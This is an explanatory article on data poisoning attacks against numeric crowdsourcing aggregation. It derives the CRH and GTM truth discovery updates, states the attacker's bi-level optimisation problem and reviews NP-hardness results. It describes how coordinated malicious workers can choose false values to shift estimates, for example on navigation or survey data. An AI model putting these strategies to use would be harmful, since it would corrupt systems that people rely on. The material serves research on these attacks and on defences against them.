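# Poisoning numeric crowd labels: bi-level optimisation attacks on weighted truth discovery

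## Numeric crowd labels and how they can be poisoned

Crowdsourcing means asking many people the same question, often strangers paid a few cents each, and merging their answers into one. Researchers use it to label text and navigation services use it to map traffic, and many of the answers are numbers. Anyone who controls a few of the respondents can choose their numbers to shift the merged result. Since the late 2010s, researchers have worked out, in a small literature, how attackers can choose those numbers effectively and how systems can defend against them.

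Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected numeric crowd labels with no attacker involved. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, to rate the feelings that news headlines express. For example, the headline "Outcry at N Korea 'nuclear test'" had a surprise score of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Ten people scored each headline for surprise, for five other emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total. The researchers then averaged the ten scores. One hired rater's surprise scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.201, but the average of ten raters reached 0.496, slightly better than the 0.464 that a single expert reached against the other experts.

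In this field, a worker is any source that supplies a number, such as a person, a weather sensor or an account. Snow and colleagues noted that Mechanical Turk can guarantee ten different accounts per question but not ten different people, because one person could break the rules and open several accounts. An item is one thing whose value the system has to estimate. The surprise and the fear in a headline are separate items, so 100 headlines with seven scores each make 700 items. Aggregation is the step in which a server combines the answers on an item into a single estimate.

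Surprise scores are numeric labels, which many papers call continuous. Categorical labels are choices from a fixed list, such as "yes" or "no", or the make of a car. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) treats the two as different kinds of task, and the difference matters to an attacker. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies categorical labels and gives the example of a question on which one answer leads another by 100 votes to 2. A handful of false votes would not change that result. But when numeric labels are averaged, every false answer moves the average at least a little, however many people answer honestly.

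### Why a plain average is fragile

As an illustration with made-up ratings, suppose ten honest workers rate how surprising a headline is on a scale from 0 to 100. They answer 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60 and 85, so their mean is 40. An attacker then adds an eleventh worker, who answers v. The new average is (400 + v)/11, which equals 40 + (v − 40)/11, so the attacker moves the average by one eleventh of the gap between v and the honest mean. An answer of 100 raises the estimate from 40 to about 45.5. If the server doesn't check that answers are between 0 and 100, an answer of 10,000 raises it to about 945, and larger answers can raise it without limit.

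By the same arithmetic, if any number of malicious workers all report v, the average shifts by α(v − honest mean). Here α is the malicious fraction, which is the number of malicious workers divided by the total number of workers, honest and malicious. One malicious worker joining ten honest ones gives an α of 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Honest workers also supply bad numbers, but averaging reduces their errors fairly well. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, and they partly cancel as more people answer. Malicious workers deliberately push the average in the same direction, so recruiting more of them makes it less accurate. Tahmasebian and colleagues distinguish unreliable workers, who err without a plan, from malicious workers, who report false answers strategically.

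A plain average also gives careless workers the same weight as careful ones, which is a problem even without attackers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, call this the biggest shortcoming of voting and averaging. The truth discovery methods they survey estimate each worker's reliability from the answers themselves and use it as a weight, so a worker who is usually near the consensus counts for more. The weights also give some protection against malicious workers, but Huang, Pan and Gong, in *Robust Truth Discovery Against Data Poisoning in Mobile Crowdsensing*, found that carefully chosen false values still distort the results.

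### What counts as poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by "either inserting or modifying" samples. Research on crowd systems mostly studies insertion. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the attacker adds malicious workers and chooses their numbers but leaves the honest workers' answers unchanged. Fang, Sun and colleagues consider this more realistic than altering data that other people have already supplied. The attacker in Miao and colleagues' work can likewise create or recruit workers but cannot change anyone else's answers.

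The restriction considerably limits the attacker's influence. In the made-up example, changing the honest 85 to a 10 would lower the mean by 7.5 points, while adding a new worker who answers 10 lowers it by only 2.7. Leaving the honest data unchanged also provides a baseline, the pre-attack estimate, which is the value the system would compute for an item from honest workers alone.

Papers define data poisoning differently. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a scheme for collecting data from people's mobile devices, counts both deliberate falsehoods and data that merely fails to meet the task's requirements as data poisoning in its threat model. The attacks that matter for numeric truth discovery are deliberate, and usually one attacker coordinates all the malicious workers.

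Poisoning a crowd also differs from poisoning an ordinary machine-learning model. The owner of a spam filter can hold back some emails with known answers and use them to monitor accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that attacks which degrade a whole model usually show up in such figures. A crowd system typically has no known answers, because the crowd was asked to supply them. Tahmasebian and colleagues add that a machine-learning record tends to contain rich detail, such as all the pixels of an image, whereas a crowd system has a few ratings per item and nothing else to check them against. They conclude that crowd systems are more vulnerable.

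### What the attacker wants

The motives suggested in the literature are mostly selfish or commercial. Tahmasebian and colleagues suggest that a driver might tell the navigation app Waze that a road has heavy traffic in order to have it to himself. Fang and colleagues mention sending a navigation service's users on wrong or even dangerous routes, or damaging a competitor's system. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) raises the same worry about the travel data that phone users share with Google.

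The attacker must either push estimates as far as possible or steer them to a chosen value. Miao and colleagues call these the availability attack and the target attack.

Most work on numeric truth discovery assumes the attacker just wants to push. In the version of Fang and colleagues, the attacker picks a set T of targeted items, meaning the items whose estimates it wants to distort, and maximises

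(1/|T|) Σ (estimate after the attack − estimate before the attack)²

where the sum runs over the targeted items. A good name for this quantity is the mean squared shift. Squaring makes a push upwards count the same as a push downwards, and it makes large shifts count for much more than small ones: moving one item by 10 points is worth as much as moving a hundred items by 1 point each. Huang and colleagues use the same squared distance but add it up over every item in the system.

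The baseline in that formula is the pre-attack estimate, not the truth, which the attacker generally does not know either. Fang and colleagues call the result "estimation error", which is a little misleading. For example, if the headline with an honest mean of 40 had a true surprise score of 45, a malicious answer of 85 would lift the estimate to about 44.1. The attack would score 16.7, the squared shift, even though it made the estimate more accurate.

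Steering the result to a chosen value requires more precision. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, imagine a company that surveys its customers' incomes and a rival that wants the survey to produce a particular wrong figure, so that middle-income customers look poorer than they are. With a plain average, if the answers of n honest workers sum to S, m malicious workers reach a target mean μ when their answers sum to (n + m)μ − S.

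A single malicious worker would have to answer 11 × 45 − 400 = 95 to move the headline's estimate from 40 to exactly 45. Two malicious workers need answers that add up to 140, which they can split as 70 and 70 or as 55 and 85, so they have some room to look natural. Li and colleagues' attacker also fixes the variance of the incomes, which adds a second equation for the sum of the squared answers. They also point out that pushing is a special case of steering, because an attacker can set an absurdly high or low target.

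The word "targeted" is used in two senses. Miao and colleagues use "target" to mean a value the attacker wants the system to output. Tahmasebian and colleagues call an attack targeted when it is aimed at some of the items instead of all of them, and the NIST taxonomy similarly uses the term for attacks on a small number of samples. A targeted item in this second sense is one the attacker has singled out, and the attacker may well want only to push its estimate as far as possible, not to a particular value.

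### What the attacker can do and know

The attacker controls a minority of the workers. Miao and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that an attacker whose workers outnumber the honest ones hardly needs a strategy. Huang and colleagues cap the attacker's share at 20 percent because an attacker can afford to hire only a limited number of people. In their tests, they add up to four malicious workers to sixteen honest sources.

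Malicious workers can be a small share of the crowd but still give a large share of the answers to a particular item. One set of product comparisons that Tahmasebian and colleagues use has 176 workers but only three answers per question. If 5 percent of such a crowd were malicious, that would be nine workers, enough to outnumber the honest workers on any question they all answered. Fang and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the fraction to each targeted item separately. As in the headline example, an item with ten honest answers and an α of 10 percent gets 10 × 0.1/0.9 malicious answers, which rounds down to one.

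The attacker also keeps its numbers inside the allowed range, the interval between the lowest and highest honest answers on the item, because a value outside it could be detected as an outlier. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues treat this as a rule that the server enforces. The allowed range for the headline is 10 to 85, so a single malicious worker can raise the estimate to 44.1 at most. Without this limit, an answer of 10,000 raised it to 945.

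The range also makes the best pushing attack against a plain average simple. Every malicious worker reports whichever end of the range is farther from the honest mean. Here that end is 85, and two malicious workers bring the estimate to 47.5. This attack works less well against a weighted average, because a worker who reports the far end on item after item starts to look unreliable and loses influence. The attacker then has to solve an optimisation problem to choose which items to attack and how extreme the reports should be.

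To solve that problem, the attacker needs information about the aggregation method and the honest answers. The standard assumption is that it knows the method, including how the server computes the weights. Its knowledge of the honest answers varies. Under full knowledge, it sees all of them, which is plausible when the data are public, as in Fang and colleagues' example of crowd-sourced weather reports. Under partial knowledge, it sees only some of the honest answers on the targeted items and doesn't need to see any on the other items.

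In the NIST taxonomy these correspond roughly to white-box and gray-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. An attacker with partial knowledge has to guess the pre-attack estimate it is trying to move away from, and the lowest and highest answers it has seen may not reach the ends of the allowed range. An attacker that had seen every rating of the headline except the 85 would assume the range ended at 60, and its one malicious worker would raise the estimate by 1.8 points instead of 4.1.

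## How weighted truth discovery computes estimates and weights

Truth discovery methods have to estimate both the item values and the workers' weights from the same answers. The server uses its current estimates of the values to set the weights, uses the weights to compute better estimates, and repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. Fang and colleagues attack two such methods, CRH and GTM. Miao and colleagues attack only CRH, as do Huang and colleagues.

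### The CRH objective

Li, Li and colleagues introduced CRH (Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data) in 2014, in *Resolving Conflicts in Heterogeneous Data by Truth Discovery and Source Reliability Estimation*, as a way to merge databases that disagree. In one example, three databases give a man's height as 1.72, 1.70 and 1.90 metres, which average to 1.77. The third database also disagrees with the other two about everyone else in the table, so CRH gives it almost no weight and estimates the man's height as 1.72.

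Write y_ui for the answer of worker u on item i, x_i for the estimate of item i, and w_u for the worker's weight. The worker's total distance is

D_u = Σ (y_ui − x_i)²

where the sum runs over the items that the worker answered. CRH looks for the estimates and weights that

minimise Σ w_u D_u, subject to Σ exp(−w_u) = 1

where both sums run over all workers. If a worker has a large weight, any distance from that worker's answers adds a lot to the objective, so the best estimates lie close to them.

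Gao, Li and colleagues note in *Truth Discovery and Crowdsourcing Aggregation* that without the constraint, the objective could go to minus infinity, because the server could choose hugely negative weights. With at least two workers, the constraint keeps every exp(−w_u) below 1, so every weight is positive. It also means that one worker's weight can rise only if another's falls.

CRH allows distance measures other than squared distance. The squared version that Li and colleagues define also divides by the standard deviation of the answers on the item, so that items with widely scattered answers count for less. Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use the plain square. Li and colleagues warn that squared distance is sensitive to outliers and suits only data from which outliers have already been removed. In their own experiments on numeric data, they use absolute distance instead, which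 replaces the weighted average with a weighted median. The attacks on numeric labels therefore target a version of CRH already known to be sensitive to outliers, although an attacker who stays inside the allowed range doesn't produce the extreme outliers that Li and colleagues had in mind.

### Deriving the two updates

CRH alternates between two easier problems. In one, the server keeps the weights fixed and looks for the best estimates. Each item then separates from the others, and setting the derivative of Σ w_u (y_ui − x_i)² with respect to x_i to zero gives the weighted average

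x_i = Σ w_u y_ui / Σ w_u

over the workers who answered item i.

In the other problem, the server keeps the estimates fixed, so every D_u is a known number, and looks for the best weights. Li and colleagues substitute t_u = exp(−w_u), which turns the problem into minimising −Σ D_u log t_u subject to Σ t_u = 1. The negative logarithm is convex and the constraint is linear, so any point where the slope vanishes along the constraint is the global minimum. To find it, they add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

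L = −Σ D_u log t_u + λ(Σ t_u − 1)

Setting the derivative with respect to t_u to zero gives −D_u/t_u + λ = 0, so t_u = D_u/λ. The t_u have to add up to 1, so λ must equal the total distance of all workers, Σ D_k. Then t_u is worker u's share of the total distance, and since w_u = −log t_u,

w_u = log(Σ D_k / D_u)

A worker responsible for half of the total distance gets a weight of log 2, or 0.69, and a worker responsible for a hundredth gets log 100, or 4.6. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every weight by the same number, so it doesn't change the weighted averages.

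Neither update can raise the objective, and Li and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a stationary point. That point may not be the global minimum, because the objective isn't convex in the estimates and weights together.

### Four workers and three items

Suppose four honest workers estimate three temperatures. Workers 1 to 4 answer 20, 21, 19 and 24 on item A, 30, 31, 29 and 26 on item B, and 25, 24, 26 and 30 on item C. Workers 1, 2 and 3 roughly agree, and worker 4 differs from them by several degrees on every item.

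With equal weights, the estimates are the plain averages 21, 29 and 26.25. Worker 1's squared distances from them are 1, 1 and 1.5625, for a total of 3.5625. The totals for workers 2, 3 and 4 are 9.0625, 4.0625 and 32.0625, and the four totals sum to 48.75. Worker 1's new weight is therefore log(48.75/3.5625) = 2.62, while worker 4, with about two thirds of the total distance, gets 0.42. The new weighted average for item A is 20.12, almost a degree below the plain average.

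| Round | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | equal | equal | equal | equal | 21.00 | 29.00 | 26.25 |
| 1 | 2.62 | 1.68 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 20.12 | 29.66 | 25.40 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 0.13 | 19.98 | 29.88 | 25.13 |
| 3 | 7.58 | 2.84 | 3.20 | 0.11 | 20.00 | 29.94 | 25.06 |
| 5 | 9.75 | 2.99 | 3.07 | 0.10 | 20.02 | 29.97 | 25.04 |
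| Limit | 10.14 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 0.10 | 20.02 | 29.97 | 25.03 |

The objective falls from 67.6 with equal weights to 23.9 at convergence, with most of the drop in the first two rounds. As intended, worker 4 ends up with less than one percent of the total weight.

Worker 1's final weight of 62 percent is less obviously justified. Workers 1, 2 and 3 differ by only a degree or two, and nothing in the data shows that worker 1 is right. Worker 1 gets a slightly higher weight in the first round because their answers happen to be in the middle. That pulls the estimates towards worker 1's answers, which makes worker 1 look even more accurate. By the end, the estimates nearly match worker 1's answers.

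The logarithm weakens this feedback. Worker 1's final total distance is more than 1,200 times smaller than worker 2's, but worker 1's weight is only 3.4 times larger. The weight still has no upper limit. If a worker's answers matched the estimates exactly, D_u would be zero and the weight infinite, so a working program needs a safeguard for this case.

In practice, Li and colleagues divide the largest total distance by D_u, instead of the sum of all the distances, so that reliable workers stand out more. The worst worker then always gets a weight of log 1, or zero. In the example, worker 4 would drop out in the first round and the estimate for item A would be 19.85 instead of 20.12. The weights they print for the three databases, 0.67, 0.41 and 0.01, seem more likely to come from this rule than from the one they derive, because the exp(−w) terms add up to about 2.2, and under the derived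 rule they would add up to 1.

Replacing the 1 in this constraint with another constant c would change the results, although they remark that it wouldn't. It would lower every weight by log c, which changes the ratios between the weights and therefore the averages. The attack papers all print the version with the sum.

### GTM: a variance for each worker

The Gaussian Truth Model (GTM) uses a similar back-and-forth, derived from probability theory. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Truth finding in databases* (2013), proposes a Bayesian method for numeric data such as prices, census figures and weather readings, on the grounds that quality problems can be even worse there than in categorical data. According to the survey *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), GTM represents a source's quality by a variance, with a lower variance indicating a better source.

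In the formulas Fang and colleagues give, GTM first converts the answers to z-scores, the number of standard deviations each lies above or below the mean. It then assumes that each item's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance σ0². Each worker has an error variance σ_u², which comes from an inverse gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown variances, with parameters a and b. An answer is the true value plus a normally distributed error with the worker's variance. The distributions for the true values and the variances are the priors, meaning what the model assumes before it uses any answers.

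Multiplying the probabilities together and taking the logarithm gives the log posterior, which measures how plausible a set of estimates and variances is in light of the answers. Apart from a constant, it is

−Σ_u [(a + 1) log σ_u² + b/σ_u²] − Σ_i (x_i − μ0)²/(2σ0²) − Σ_i Σ_u [½ log σ_u² + (y_ui − x_i)²/(2σ_u²)]

To find the most plausible values, the server has to maximise this expression. Fang and colleagues print it with the same minus signs but say to minimise it. That can't be right as written, because moving any estimate towards infinity makes the expression arbitrarily low. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), which applies a closely related model to yes-or-no labels, correctly minimises the negative log-likelihood.

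The mistake doesn't affect the update formulas, since these only require the derivatives to be zero. For the estimates, in what Fang and colleagues call the E-step, that gives

x_i = (μ0/σ0² + Σ y_ui/σ_u²) / (1/σ0² + Σ 1/σ_u²)

This is a weighted average in which each worker's weight is 1/σ_u². The prior acts like one extra worker who answers μ0 on every item, and it matters most on items with few real answers. For the variances, in the M-step, the result is

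σ_u² = (2b + D_u) / (2(a + 1) + n_u)

where n_u is the number of items the worker answered and D_u is the total squared distance, as in CRH.

The names "E-step" and "M-step" come from expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm for models with hidden quantities, but they apply only loosely here. A full E-step would also compute the uncertainty of each estimate, and the M-step would add that uncertainty to the worker's squared distances. The printed formulas treat the current estimates as exact. In effect, they optimise one objective by alternating between two sets of unknowns, as CRH does.

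### The prior as a limit on apparent reliability

GTM's weights respond to accuracy much more sharply than CRH's. Halving a worker's total distance adds at most 0.69 to the weight in CRH, but would double the weight in GTM if there were no prior, because the variance would then be D_u/n_u. Without a prior, worker 1's small early advantage in the four-worker example would grow until the estimates depended almost entirely on worker 1. After three rounds worker 1's total distance would be about 0.0002, and a round later the estimates would match worker 1's answers to several decimal places.

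The prior prevents this. Since D_u can't be negative, the variance can't fall below 2b/(2(a + 1) + n_u), however well the worker agrees with the estimates. Suppose a = b = 1, the temperatures aren't converted to z-scores, and the prior on the true values is too wide to have any influence. A worker who answers three items then has a variance of at least 2/7, or 0.286. At convergence, worker 1's variance is 0.290, just above this limit, and workers 2, 3 and 4 have variances of 0.78, 0.66 and 8.07. The estimates are 20.04, 29.89 and 25.13, close to those of CRH, and worker 1 holds 54 percent of the weight.

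The limit depends on how many items the worker has answered. With the same a and b, a perfect record on one item gives a variance of 0.4 and so a weight of 2.5, while a perfect record on 100 items gives a weight of 52. The prior in the formula from *Truth Inference at Scale* adds one fixed number to the worker's count of answers and another to the squared error. GTM's prior likewise works as if every worker had already answered 2(a + 1) items with a total squared error of 2b, so a worker needs many real answers to outweigh it.

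The prior also makes bad workers look more reliable than they are when they have given few answers. Someone whose answers are typically four degrees off would get a variance of 15.4 after 100 answers but only 3.6 after one, because the imaginary record is much better than the real one.

### Summed and averaged distance

In the CRH formulas given in the attack papers by Fang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues, D_u is a worker's total distance over the items they answered, not divided by the number of items. Workers who answer fewer items therefore accumulate less distance and get higher weights, even when they are no more accurate.

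Suppose 20 workers are equally good, each with a squared distance of 4 on every item they answer. Nineteen of them answer 30 items each, so each has a total distance of 120. The last one answers three items and has a total of 12. The rule gives each of the nineteen a weight of log(2,292/120), or 2.95, and the last one log(2,292/12), or 5.25. The last worker's answers count almost 1.8 times as much because that worker answered a tenth as many items. If the server used each worker's average distance instead, all 20 would have a weight of log 20, or 3.0.

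The original CRH paper addressed this problem. Its main formula assumes, for simplicity, that every source covers every item, in which case summing and averaging give identical weights. In a short passage on missing values, Li and colleagues add that the server can divide each source's distance by its number of observations when sources differ a lot in how many they supply. *Conflicts to Harmony*, an extended version published in 2016, repeats this advice and puts it more firmly for large data sets processed in parallel, where it says the errors "should be normalized". The attack papers use the sum without this division.

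How much this matters depends on the data. Huang and colleagues' formula has every source answering every item, so dividing would change nothing. Fang and colleagues also use a set of 700 items with ten ratings per item from a pool of 38 workers, or 184 ratings per worker on average. Under the printed rule, any worker who rated far fewer items would have had an advantage, as would malicious workers who answer only a few.

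Averaging a worker's distances corrects for the number of answers, but the average is still unreliable when the worker has given only a few. A worker who gives one answer that happens to match the estimate has an average distance of zero. In *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, Li, Li and colleagues describe a reliability score based on a single answer as in some sense totally random. Workers with few answers were common in a quiz game they ran through a phone app, where 38,196 users gave 221,653 answers, an average of fewer than six each. Most users answered very few questions, while a few answered many.

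Ignoring the small contributors makes the results worse. In a collection of city populations, removing every source with less than one percent as many entries as the largest one discarded a fifth of the data and left 12 percent of the items without an estimate. The estimates also became less accurate.

"A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data" argues against using a prior like GTM's, because someone has to choose its strength and one setting is unlikely to suit both a source with two answers and a source with thousands. Its method, CATD, weights each source according to a confidence interval for the source's variance, which is very wide when there are few answers. For a single answer, the upper end of a 95 percent interval is about a thousand times the squared error, so even a lucky guess usually earns little weight.

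GTM's formula includes the number of answers, n_u, but workers who answer fewer items can still get more weight. With a = b = 1, the 20 equally good workers would get variances of 3.6 if they answered 30 items and 2.0 if they answered three, so those who answered three would again count about 1.8 times as much. Here the cause is the prior, which corresponds to a variance of about b/(a + 1), or 0.5, while these workers' actual variance is 4. With a prior centred on 4, they would all get the same weight, whereas a CRH server that sums distances has no such setting to correct.

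### What the methods assume about workers

Both methods give each worker a single weight for all items. *Conflicts to Harmony* calls this source weight consistency and suggests splitting a worker's weight when this assumption doesn't hold, for instance when someone knows one subject well and another badly.

They also treat the workers' errors as independent. GTM's formula multiplies the probabilities of all the answers as though each were an independent measurement. CRH has no explicit probability model, but Li and colleagues don't consider dependence between sources and leave it for future work. Huang and colleagues state that their honest workers sense data independently. Gao and colleagues list the same assumption for a related model for categorical data, along with an equally important one, that most of the data from many sources isn't wrong.

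Honest sources can break these assumptions, for example when several weather sites republish the same feed. Suppose two more workers join the four in the example and copy worker 4's answers. The plain averages become 22, 28 and 27.5. CRH starts from these averages and moves further towards the copied answers with each round, ending at about 22.9, 27.1 and 28.6. The three workers with identical answers each get a weight of 3.2, while worker 1's weight falls from 10.14 to 1.3. For workers 1, 2 and 3, who answered independently, the weighted result is now worse than a plain average.

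Gao and colleagues describe methods that check for copying by testing whether sources share the same mistakes, since independent sources seldom do. Neither CRH nor GTM includes such a check. Fang and colleagues observe that most truth discovery algorithms are designed on the assumption that every worker is benign and all errors come from unavoidable randomness. When several workers agree, the algorithms count their agreement as evidence that they are right, even if one person is choosing all their answers.

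## The attack as a two-level optimisation problem, and why it is hard to solve exactly

The server recomputes every weight after the false answers arrive, so an attacker must work out how the server would respond to each of two sets of false answers to compare them.

This makes the attack a bi-level problem, an optimisation problem with a second optimisation problem among its constraints. *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, by Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues, traces such problems to the leader-follower games that von Stackelberg described in 1934. The leader moves first, knowing that the follower will then make the choice that is best for itself. Here the attacker leads and the server follows, although the server doesn't take the attacker into account and just fits estimates and weights to the answers it has.

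### The problem written out

In symbols, the attacker wants to

maximise (1/|T|) Σ (x̂_t − x⁰_t)² over all false values z_vt

subject to l_t ≤ z_vt ≤ h_t for every malicious worker v and each targeted item t that v answers,

where the estimates x̂ and the weights w

minimise Σ w_u D_u, subject to Σ exp(−w_u) = 1.

The first sum runs over the targeted items, and the last two run over all workers, honest and malicious.

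| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U, V | the honest workers and the malicious workers |
| T | the targeted items, of which there are \|T\| |
| z_vt | the false value that malicious worker v reports on item t |
| l_t, h_t | the lowest and highest honest answers on item t, which bound the allowed range |
| x⁰_t | the pre-attack estimate of item t |
| x̂_t | the estimate of item t after the attack |
| w_u, D_u | worker u's weight and total squared distance from the estimates |

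The attacker chooses only the false values z_vt. That choice is the upper level, and the server's computation is the lower level. The false values affect x̂_t directly, because they enter the weighted average, and indirectly, because they change the distances and therefore everyone's weights.

The lower level shown here is for CRH. For GTM, the server maximises the log posterior instead, with error variances in place of weights. Fang and colleagues write the lower level in a general form that covers both methods, but leave out the constraint on the weights, which Huang and colleagues include.

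Solving the definition of the malicious fraction, α = |V|/(|U| + |V|), for the number of malicious workers and rounding down gives

|V| = ⌊α|U|/(1 − α)⌋

For the set of 700 emotion scores from 38 workers, an α of 10 percent allows 4.2 malicious workers, so the attacker gets four. Each targeted item has ten honest answers and gets one malicious answer. Fang and colleagues pick at random which of the four malicious workers gives it. They target 60 items, so each malicious worker reports about 15 false values. Each item has so few answers that, at an α of 5 percent, rounding would leave the attacker unable to place any false ones.

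The true values appear nowhere in the problem. Huang and colleagues write the computation of the pre-attack estimates as one more constraint, which makes the problem look as if it had three levels. But the pre-attack estimates depend only on honest answers, so the attacker computes them once and treats them as constants. When Huang and colleagues test the attack, however, they measure the distance from the true temperatures. If θ_t is the true value of item t, then

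(x̂_t − θ_t)² = (x̂_t − x⁰_t)² + 2(x̂_t − x⁰_t)(x⁰_t − θ_t) + (x⁰_t − θ_t)²

The attack maximises only the first term on the right-hand side. The middle term is negative whenever the attacker happens to push the estimate towards the truth, as in the earlier headline example.

### The 2019 and 2021 versions

In 2019, after Miao and colleagues had posed bi-level attacks on categorical answers, Huang, Pan and Gong posed the problem for numeric answers. Their attacker targets every item and sees every honest answer, and the server runs CRH. In their test, 16 weather websites report the temperature in 30 cities. Each malicious worker also reports on every city, so an attacker with four workers must choose 120 false values.

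Fang and colleagues' version, published in 2021, added GTM, let the attacker choose its targets and covered an attacker who sees only some of the honest answers. They describe research on poisoning continuous labels as "still quite limited" and don't cite the 2019 paper. Later work has tended to divide the credit. *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites Fang and colleagues for the attack and Huang and colleagues mainly for a defence, although both papers contain the CRH attack.

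### What is known about NP-hardness

Fang and colleagues justify using an approximate method by noting that bi-level optimisation is NP-hard in general. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

The source they cite is a 1992 paper by Hansen, Jaumard and Savard, which first circulated as *New Branch and Bound Rules for Linear Bilevel Programming* (1989). It covers problems in which both levels are linear, so all objectives and constraints are weighted sums of the variables. Linear problems with one level are easy to solve, even with very many variables. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard proved that problems with two linear levels are strongly NP-hard, meaning they remain hard even if all the numbers involved are small.

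According to Kleinert and colleagues, the proof starts from a graph problem called KERNEL. The task is to decide whether a network of one-way links contains a set of nodes that have no links among themselves but together link directly to every other node. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard showed how to translate any instance of KERNEL into a linear bi-level problem, so a fast method for solving linear bi-level problems would also solve KERNEL.

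Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP*, sketches a simpler construction that shows where the difficulty comes from. The leader picks a number x between 0 and 1. The follower then picks the largest y that is no greater than x and no greater than 1 − x, so y is the smaller of x and 1 − x. If the leader must also ensure that y = 0, x has to be exactly 0 or 1. The follower's problem therefore turns a continuous choice into a yes-or-no choice, using only linear formulas.

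Yes-or-no choices can encode hard problems. Suppose a host wants to invite as many people as possible from a group of three, but no two of them get on, so no two can be invited together. Each person gets a 1 if invited and a 0 if not, and each pair's numbers must add up to at most 1. If fractions were allowed, each person could get ½, for a total of 1.5, but with only 0 and 1 the host can invite just one person. With thousands of people and an arbitrary list of feuds, this is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

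Prokopyev and Ralphs (2024), in *On the Complexity of Finding Locally Optimal Solutions in Bilevel Linear Optimization*, note that the 1992 result holds even when the leader and the follower have exactly opposite objectives. *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions* (2025) reports that bilevel linear programs stay NP-hard even when the leader controls only one variable.

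Prokopyev and Ralphs also prove that it is NP-hard to find even a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve. In their example of a local optimum that is not the best solution, a leader maximises x − 10y, where y is again the smaller of x and 1 − x. At x = 0 the leader scores 0, and any small increase in x lowers the score. The best choice is x = 1, which scores 1, but a leader who starts near 0 and makes only small changes that raise the score will never reach it.

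None of this proves that attacking CRH or GTM is NP-hard, because an NP-hard class of problems can also contain easy ones. For example, an attack on a server that takes the plain average is a bi-level problem, since the average is the value of x that minimises Σ (y_u − x)², but the attacker can solve it just by reporting the far end of the range.

Papers on these attacks sometimes skip this distinction. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to LDP-Based Privacy-Preserving Crowdsensing*, study an attack on CRH when workers add random noise to protect their privacy. They call the problem "bi-level and NP-hard" because one of its constraints is itself an optimisation problem. Fang and colleagues qualify the claim with "in general" at one point, but elsewhere they call their own problem NP-hard without proving it.

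Nobody appears to have published a proof that the CRH or GTM attack is hard to optimise. Buchheim's construction doesn't carry over directly, since it relies on inequality constraints in the follower's problem, and the CRH server's problem has none. A proof would have to encode a hard problem in the honest workers' answers. That may well be possible, but for now the evidence of hardness comes from the structure of the attack problem.

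### CRH as distance times entropy

One source of difficulty is the server's own problem. Substituting the optimal weights, w_u = log(S/D_u) with S as the total distance of all workers, into the CRH objective leaves a function of the estimates alone:

Σ w_u D_u = Σ D_u log(S/D_u) = S × Σ p_u log(1/p_u)

Here p_u = D_u/S is worker u's share of the total distance. The last sum is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the distance is spread over the workers. With n workers, it is log n if all shares are equal and zero if one worker accounts for all the distance. *Learning the Truth Vector in High Dimensions* (Ding and Xu, 2020) derived this form and showed that CRH is equivalent to choosing the estimates that minimise the total distance times this entropy.

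CRH can therefore converge to a larger total distance if a few workers account for most of it. In the earlier example with four workers and three temperatures, the plain averages give a total distance of 48.75 and an entropy of 0.99. After CRH converges, the total distance has risen to about 62, but the entropy has dropped to 0.38 because worker 4 accounts for 90 percent of the distance. An attacker would like honest workers to account for most of the distance instead.

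The product isn't convex in the estimates. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, so it can't have two separate valleys. Ding and Xu show that CRH can have two valleys even with only two workers. Suppose there is one item, and worker 1 answers 0 while worker 2 answers 1. Their answers' squared distances from an estimate x are x² and (1 − x)².

| Estimate | Total distance | Entropy | Product |
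|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.203 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The objective is zero at both workers' answers, so CRH has two equally good solutions that contradict each other. Each relies entirely on one worker and ignores the other. The constraint on the weights doesn't prevent this kind of trivial solution when there are only two workers, although Ding and Xu argue for the constraint on the grounds that it rules out such solutions and simpler ones such as Σ w_u = 1 don't.

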